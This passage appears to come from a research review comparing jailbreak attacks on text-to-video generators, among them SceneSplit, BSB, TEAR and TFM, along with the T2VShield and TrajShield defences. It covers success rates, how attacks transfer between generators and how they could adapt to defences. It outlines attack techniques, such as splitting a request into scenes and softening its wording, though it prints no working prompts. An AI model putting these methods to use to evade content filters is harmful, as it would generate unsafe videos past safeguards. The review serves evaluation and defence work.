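| DACA | 43.4% | 61.4% | 72.9% | 9.6% | 18.5% |
| T2V-OptJail | 44.3% | 57.1% | 77.1% | 9.0% | Not tested |
| BSB | 26.6% | 38.6% | 47.1% | 5.0% | 64.0% |
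| SceneSplit | 12.9% | 24.3% | 35.7% | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| SPARK | 17.7% | 21.4% | 25.7% | 2.5% | Not tested |
| TFM | 13.1% | 20.0% | 27.1% | 2.2% | Not tested |

With ten queries, DACA succeeded on about 16 more requests than BSB and 26 more than SceneSplit, and those gaps are too large to be due to chance. It succeeded on only three more than T2V-OptJail, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

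### More tries explain DACA's level

DACA scored higher in Fang and colleagues' test because it had ten chances, not because it was more reliable. It succeeded on 9.6% of queries, compared with an average of 18.5% per prompt in Peng and colleagues' test, under a looser definition of success. Ten independent tries at 9.6% each would produce at least one success 63% of the time, close to the 61.4% that Fang and colleagues measured.

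Peng and colleagues' ranking may also reflect differences in how many tries each attack got. They submitted DACA's finished prompts directly, apparently one per request, while BSB could generate up to nine videos. They followed each attack's original procedure as closely as possible, which for SceneSplit would mean up to 15 attempts. If each DACA prompt had an independent 18.5% chance of success, four different prompts for the same request would succeed at least once 56% of the time, slightly above SceneSplit's average.

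But the number of tries can't explain SceneSplit's poor result on CogVideoX, because every attack in that test got ten queries. DACA's success rate per query was more than three times SceneSplit's.

Fang and colleagues also fixed each attack's list of prompts in advance, so SceneSplit couldn't revise a scene based on the generated video and BSB couldn't use its video checks. Losing this feedback surely hurt both. But in SceneSplit's own paper, its first prompt alone had succeeded on 42.7% of requests on Veo 2. On CogVideoX, ten prompts reached 24.3%. Without its video checks, BSB had reached 60.4% on Veo 3.1.

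### Which requests they kept

The two papers used different categories, but five of Fang and colleagues' six also appear in Peng and colleagues' test: pornography, violence, gore, disturbing content and illegal activities. In those five, Peng and colleagues' average success rates are 23.6% for DACA, 65.3% for SceneSplit and 79.1% for BSB. SceneSplit's lead over DACA grows from 35 points to 42, so comparing only the shared categories widens the conflict between the papers.

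Fang and colleagues dropped 20 of their 90 requests because at least one attack couldn't supply ten prompts. This could have removed the requests that suited SceneSplit best. But if SceneSplit had succeeded on all 20 and DACA on none, SceneSplit would still have only about 37 successes out of 90 to DACA's 43, so the selection can't explain DACA's lead over SceneSplit. The same calculation rules out this explanation for DACA's leads over SPARK and TFM. BSB could have overtaken DACA, but only by succeeding on at least 17 of the 20 while DACA failed on all of them.

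The strict definition of success isn't responsible either. Without the persistence condition, DACA's rate is still twice SceneSplit's.

### The filter, the clip and the generator

Fang and colleagues' lenient text filter helps attacks that stay close to the original request. But it can't explain SceneSplit's limited success, because most of SceneSplit's queries passed the filter and produced a safe video.

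A stricter filter could restore Peng and colleagues' ranking only by blocking DACA's prompts. For SceneSplit to match DACA's success rate per query, the filter would have to block about 70% of DACA's successful prompts and none of SceneSplit's. For BSB to match DACA, the filter would have to block about half of DACA's successful prompts. The filters on Veo or Sora 2 may well do this, but neither paper reports how often they refused DACA's prompts.

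Short clips are another plausible cause. Each video had 17 frames, or about two seconds, which leaves little time for several scenes or for a before and an after. SceneSplit, BSB and TFM all need that time. DACA and T2V-OptJail, which mostly describe one scene, did well. SPARK is an exception, because its prompts also describe one scene (with a sound and a visual style) but it did as badly as TFM.

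Like the other three, SPARK relies on the generator to infer content that the prompt only implies. CogVideoX-5B, running at 20 denoising steps, may not be able to do that. The results for pornography are consistent with this. Within five queries, DACA succeeded on 53% of those requests and SceneSplit and TFM on none, although SceneSplit had beaten DACA in this category on all four services that Peng and colleagues tested. Nudity doesn't need a second scene, so clip length alone is unlikely to explain a rate of zero.

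Someone could test whether the clip settings or the generator caused SceneSplit's low success rate by running the same prompts on CogVideoX-5B at its normal 49 frames and 50 steps. If the success rate rises, the settings caused the low result.

### Are these the same attacks?

Fang and colleagues may also have tested different versions of the attacks. They describe BSB as building prompts around "security decision boundaries", meaning prompts that a filter only just lets through, but in BSB's own paper the boundaries are the start and end of an event. If the version they tested follows their description, they tested a different attack from BSB.

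All four attacks that rely on implied content fell well below the rates in their own papers. SPARK, for example, reached 21.4%, compared with the 52% to 60% its paper reported. One faulty reimplementation wouldn't explain all four drops. A shared cause, such as the generator or the missing feedback, seems more likely, though reimplementation may have lowered the rates further.

The three papers that report conflicting results for DACA also aren't independent. Jiayang Liu is an author of all three, which introduced T2V-OptJail, BSB and TempQ-Jail. The two low sets of results may come from the same copy of DACA, in which case the second is weaker confirmation than it seems. Fang and colleagues cite both earlier papers but don't discuss why DACA did so much better in their own test.

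### A newer comparison on six services

*TrajShield* (2026), a defence paper, compares DACA and Ring-A-Bell with SceneSplit and SPARK on newer services: Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.1, Seedance 1.5 Pro, Hailuo 2.3 and Pixverse 5.5. SceneSplit and SPARK had higher success rates than either image attack on most of them. These results support Peng and colleagues' ranking for commercial services, but *TrajShield*'s main text doesn't state how many tries each attack had and gives DACA's rates only in a chart.

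Ring-A-Bell did relatively badly on every service except Sora 2. A mismatch between text encoders is a more likely cause than the "randomized perturbations" *TrajShield* cites, because Ring-A-Bell's strings aren't random.

The comparison is least informative on Sora 2, where even the unchanged prompts succeeded 90.7% of the time. SceneSplit succeeded 93.3% of the time and SPARK 95.1%. Over 700 requests, that is 18 more successes than the unchanged prompts for SceneSplit and 31 more for SPARK.

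Those rates are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Peng and colleagues measured 32.7% for the benchmark's prompts on Sora 2. For pornography, the two papers report 4% and 96%, each from 50 prompts. *TrajShield* used only openly unsafe prompts, which should have been easier for a filter to catch, and in OpenAI's own tests, its output filters blocked at least 96% of sexual videos. SceneSplit's rate on Sora 2 is 52.3%, 68.6% or 93.3%, depending on the paper. Differences in the judge or the route of access might explain some of this variation, but no paper tests either. Until one does, it's safer to compare attacks within a paper than to compare rates across papers.

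Fang and colleagues could investigate the conflict over DACA by submitting their first DACA prompt and their first SceneSplit prompt for each of the 70 requests to Veo 3.1. At August 2026 prices, those 140 eight-second clips would cost 448 dollars on the standard model, or 56 dollars on Veo 3.1 Lite. If DACA still succeeded more often, the cause would probably be the prompts, but if SceneSplit did, the cause would more likely be CogVideoX or the filter in front of it.

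## Do prompts keep working on other video generators, newer versions and defended systems?

Prompts made for image generators often lose their effect on video generators, but prompts tuned on one video generator seem to transfer to others much better. In the most detailed test, He and colleagues tuned TEAR's prompts on each of five generators and submitted them to the other four. Across the 20 combinations, the success rate averaged 76.4% and ranged from 68.5% to 82.6%. Each row below gives the results for one target generator.

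| Tested on | Average | Tuned on Wan 2.2 | Tuned on HunyuanVideo | Tuned on Veo 3.1 | Tuned on Hailuo 2.3 | Tuned on Ray 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 74.2% | – | 75.9% | 75.4% | 73.6% | 71.7% |
| HunyuanVideo | 76.9% | 75.4% | – | 76.0% | 80.9% | 75.1% |
| Veo 3.1 | 79.0% | 80.8% | 81.1% | – | 75.3% | 78.6% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 79.3% | 81.0% | 76.4% | 77.2% | – | 82.6% |
| Ray 2 | 72.8% | 74.3% | 72.6% | 68.5% | 75.9% | – |

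### Which prompts did they move?

HunyuanVideo produced harmful videos for 82.3% of requests with TEAR prompts tuned on it and 76.9% with TEAR prompts tuned on other models. On Wan 2.2, the rates were 80.5% and 74.2%. If He and colleagues transferred all of TEAR's final prompts, the prompts lost little effectiveness on a new model. In the main text of the paper, they don't state whether they transferred all of them or only those that had worked on the source model.

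If the 76.4% covers only prompts that had already succeeded on the source generator, where the success rate was about 81%, then only about 62% of the original requests would have led to a harmful video on both generators.

The percentages don't settle the question. Seven of the 20 could not have come from trying 390 prompts once each, and none of the four rates for prompts from Wan 2.2 fits its 314 successes in the main test. He et al. may have used a different set of prompts or averaged over several runs.

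A better baseline would be a second run on the source generator with new random noise, which would fill the empty cells in the table. If successful balloon prompts work again on the source generator only 80% of the time, a 76% success rate on another generator is almost no loss, but if they always work again, about a quarter of them stop working when moved.

Much of the 76.4% may also have little to do with tuning, since TEAR's first drafts already succeeded 57% to 71% of the time before any revision for a particular target. Any harmful video counts as a success, so a prompt can "transfer" even if the second generator produces a different scene.

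### Other prompts sent to several services

TFM, the attack in *Two Frames Matter*, uses no feedback from the target. GPT-4o reduces a request to descriptions of the video's first and last frames, then replaces sensitive words with less explicit ones. The same 700 prompts could therefore have been used on every service, though the paper doesn't confirm that they were. The paper also lists each service's filters.

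| Service | Filters listed | Unchanged requests | TFM, all categories | TFM, pornography | TFM, copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixverse V5 | Input and output | 28% | 52% | 90% | 28% |
| Hailuo 02 | Output only | 33% | 60% | 96% | 40% |
| Kling 2.1 Master | Output only | 35% | 49% | 94% | 4% |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | Input and output | 34% | 45% | 84% | 4% |

TFM succeeded more often than the unchanged requests on all four services, but the averages don't show whether the same requests succeeded on each service. TFM's success rate was 52% on Pixverse and 60% on Hailuo, so the share of requests that succeeded on both could be anywhere from 12% to 52%.

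The pornography results are more informative, because the success rates are so high that at least 32 of the 50 requests must have succeeded on all four services. For copyright, at most two of the 50 could have. How well a prompt carries over therefore depends heavily on what it asks for.

*Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* reports a smaller test, in which SceneSplit's first prompt for each of 220 requests stayed the same across experiments. With one try per request, these prompts succeeded 42.7% of the time on Veo 2 and 56.4% on Hailuo, compared with 33.1% and 40.9% for the unchanged requests. The prompts helped on both services, but they succeeded for 30 more requests on Hailuo than on Veo 2.

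### Blind filters or readable prompts?

He and colleagues conclude that the generators share a fundamental safety weakness. That weakness could be that their text filters all miss the same kind of prompt, such as a list of events that look harmless one by one. But TEAR's prompts are also ordinary prose, which any capable generator should be able to turn into a video, so they could transfer even if each service's filter missed different kinds of prompts.

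Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo have no filters, but TEAR's prompts succeeded 75.4% and 75.9% of the time when moved between them, close to the overall average. Filters therefore can't explain all of the transfer. Benchmark prompts succeeded only 37% to 41% of the time on the same two models, so TEAR had a large advantage even with no filter to evade. Some of that advantage may come from its repeated revisions, which used the judge's feedback.

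The results for the commercial services also point to differences in how well generators follow prompts. Close to 98% of TEAR's prompts passed the services' own checks. If the transferred prompts passed at a similar rate, most failed attempts produced harmless videos rather than refusals. Ray 2 was the hardest target, which fits He and colleagues' suspicion that it follows prompts less closely.

TFM's results suggest that filters still matter. Without the word substitutions, its average success rate for pornography fell from 91% to 33%. On Hailuo, success over all categories fell from 60% to 24%, although the paper lists no input filter for that service. Either Hailuo checks prompts, or the blunter wording produced more explicit videos that Hailuo's output filter caught.

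But softer wording alone made little difference in SceneSplit's tests. Requests that were paraphrased but not split into scenes succeeded 30.0% of the time on Veo 2 and 42.7% on Hailuo, within about three points of the unchanged requests on both.

Harmless prompts let us study readability without a filter. *PhyPrompt* (2026) describes a language model trained to rewrite prompts so that videos from CogVideoX-2B look more physically plausible. Its rewrites also raised a joint score for plausibility and fit to the prompt on three other generators: from 29.2% to 31.6% on LaVie, from 29.8% to 34.8% on VideoCrafter2 and from 39.4% to 42.0% on CogVideoX-5B. LaVie uses CLIP and CogVideoX uses T5, so the benefit didn't require a shared text encoder. But with 500 videos per method on each generator, each gain is small enough to be chance.

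To separate the two explanations, researchers could run a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and the same requests stated openly, on two open generators, first without a filter and then with each of two text filters. They would need to record separately whether each prompt passes the filter and whether the video shows the requested content, as Fang and colleagues do.

If open requests for a balloon succeeded 85% of the time without a filter and 10% with one, while the jailbreak prompts succeeded 75% of the time in both cases, the jailbreak's whole advantage would come from passing the filter. If the same prompts also got past the second filter, both filters would have the same weakness. But if the jailbreak prompts beat the open requests even without a filter, and success changed more with the generator than with the filter, the wording would also be making the generator more likely to produce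 the requested video.

### Do prompts survive updates?

None of the papers on SceneSplit, BSB, TEAR, TFM, T2VShield and TrajShield reports testing the same prompts on successive versions of Kling, Veo or Sora. Each gives results for only one version of a service. Most of them report how often unchanged prompts from T2VSafetyBench succeed, but comparing those rates across papers may not be a reliable substitute for testing successive versions.

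| Service and version | Tested in | Unchanged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 1.0 | Liu and colleagues | 29.3% |
| Kling 1.0 | Peng and colleagues | 35.3% |
| Kling 1.0 | *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* | 37.2% |
| Kling, version not stated | *T2VShield* | 75.5% |
| Kling 2.1 Master | *Two Frames Matter* | 35% |
| Kling 2.1 | *TrajShield* | 51.4% |
| Veo 2 | *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* | 33.1% |
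| Veo 3.1 | Peng and colleagues | 39.2% |
| Veo 3.1 | *TrajShield* | 70.3% |

The two success rates reported for Veo 3.1 differ by 31 points. The lower is 6 points above the rate for Veo 2, and the higher is more than double the Veo 2 rate. The papers drew different samples from the benchmark, and some removed prompts that earlier attacks had altered. Even *Two Frames Matter* and *TrajShield*, which share three authors and both removed such prompts, differ by 16 points on Kling 2.1.

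Equal success rates on two versions wouldn't show that the same prompts still work, either. Suppose 60 of 100 balloon prompts work on the old version of a service. On the new version, 45 of those 60 still work, along with 15 that had failed before. Both versions have a success rate of 60%, but a quarter of the prompts that worked on the old version fail on the new one.

Some of those 15 prompts would also have failed on the old version with different random noise. A proper test therefore needs to run the 60 prompts on the old version a second time. If about 15 also fail in that run, the update made little difference.

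Researchers would have to do this while both versions are available, which is no longer possible for Sora 2. A system can also change while its version number stays the same. *Two Frames Matter* warns that services may change their models and safety filters without notice. Submitting the same small set of prompts every month, and counting refusals separately from harmless videos, would help reveal such changes.

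Changing the resolution seems to matter much less. T2VShield reports success rates between 52.4% and 53.1% at four resolutions from 144 to 480, apparently on Open-Sora. The paper notes that an attacker could search at low resolution to save time. The rates give no sign of a loss, but they don't show that the same prompts worked at every resolution.

### What two defences change

T2VShield uses a multimodal language model to reason through the risks in a prompt and rewrite it, guided by examples of safe and harmful content. It then checks the finished video at three time scales, using frames and captions, and rejects the whole video if any segment looks unsafe.

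TrajShield works only on the prompt. A language model predicts how the scene will develop, finds the earliest point at which it becomes harmful, and rewrites the events from there. Neither defence needs access to the generator's weights.

The T2VShield tests used 280 prompts from T2VSafetyBench, and the TrajShield tests used 700 openly unsafe prompts. The table shows the success rates before and after each defence.

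| Defence | Generator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2VShield | Open-Sora | 52.9% | 17.2% |
| | CogVideoX | 55.6% | 22.4% |
| | Pika | 31.3% | 14.7% |
| | Luma | 28.7% | 14.2% |
| | Kling | 75.5% | 9.1% |
| TrajShield | Pixverse 5.5 | 70.0% | 15.6% |
| | Hailuo 2.3 | 68.9% | 18.1% |
| | Kling 2.1 | 51.4% | 17.6% |
| | Seedance 1.5 Pro | 69.9% | 18.3% |
| | Veo 3.1 | 70.3% | 16.0% |
| | Sora 2 | 90.7% | 20.9% |

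Both defences greatly reduced success, but these figures don't show which works better, because the prompts and most of the generators differ. T2VShield's result for Open-Sora is also uncertain, since its ablation gives 22.4% for the full method instead of 17.2%. In that ablation, rewriting with examples left success at 29.7%, and adding the output check lowered it by another seven points.

With TrajShield on, the Divide-and-Conquer Attack, Ring-A-Bell, SceneSplit and SPARK succeeded about 6% to 21% of the time across the six services. SPARK, for example, succeeded 12.9% of the time on Seedance and 18.1% on Kling. For the unchanged prompts on Pixverse, Veo and Sora 2, three human annotators gave success rates within two percentage points of the automated judge's.

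Predicting how the scene develops, as TrajShield does, seems to stop more attacks than ordinary rewriting. When a language model simply rewrote unsafe prompts, attacks still succeeded 31% of the time on Pixverse, 42% on Veo and 52% on Sora 2, compared with 16% to 21% with TrajShield.

Some defences transfer between generators less well than the attacks do. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to answer harmful prompts with a warning video, reduced attack success to 0% on CogVideoX but only to 34.3% on Open-Sora. On CogVideoX, it also roughly halved the average similarity between harmless prompts and their videos. SAFREE had weakened image-generator attacks on AnimateDiff in the VideoEraser tests, but it reduced attack success on CogVideoX only from 55.6% to 55.3%.

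### The cost to harmless prompts

Both teams measured quality on 300 harmless prompts from MSVD, a collection of captions for everyday videos. Open-Sora's videos matched their prompts as well with T2VShield as without it, and their motion was slightly smoother. The defence took about 17 seconds per prompt on an H100 graphics card.

The T2VShield paper doesn't report how many harmless videos the output check blocked, though such false alarms are probably the check's most important drawback. They could be common because the check rejects a whole video if it finds one suspicious segment. If it wrongly flagged 1% of segments at random, it would reject about 18% of harmless videos with 20 segments each.

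TrajShield barely changed how closely videos matched their prompts on Pixverse and Sora 2. On Veo, the similarity score fell from 0.717 to 0.701, nearly as low as the 0.698 for ordinary rewriting. The paper's main text doesn't report how often TrajShield altered a harmless prompt.

Everyday captions are also an easy test, because few describe scenes that could plausibly turn violent. TrajShield gives two men arguing in a car park as an example of a prompt that might lead to a fight. A film-maker could want that scene, with or without the fight. Prompts for boxing matches, surgery or war films would show more clearly how much the defence hinders legitimate users.

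### Could an attacker adapt?

The main texts of T2VShield and TrajShield report no attack designed to get past their defences. T2VShield tests its defence on a fixed set of prompts. TrajShield tests its defence against SceneSplit and SPARK, attacks that normally revise their prompts, but doesn't state whether those revisions used responses from the defended system.

An attacker could run such a search on a defended service in the usual way, because the defence is part of the black box. Farashah and colleagues' test of an image-generator defence suggests that this could make attacks succeed much more often.

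More attempts could help an attack succeed even without a better search, unless the defence stops the same requests every time. Giving each attack its full query budget on the defended system would measure this directly.

BSB might be particularly hard to adapt to TrajShield, because both use a language model to infer the missing event. An adapted search would need to find prompts where the video generator fills in the harmful middle of the event but the defence's language model fails to predict it. TrajShield's published tests include neither BSB nor TFM, the two attacks that leave out the middle of an event.
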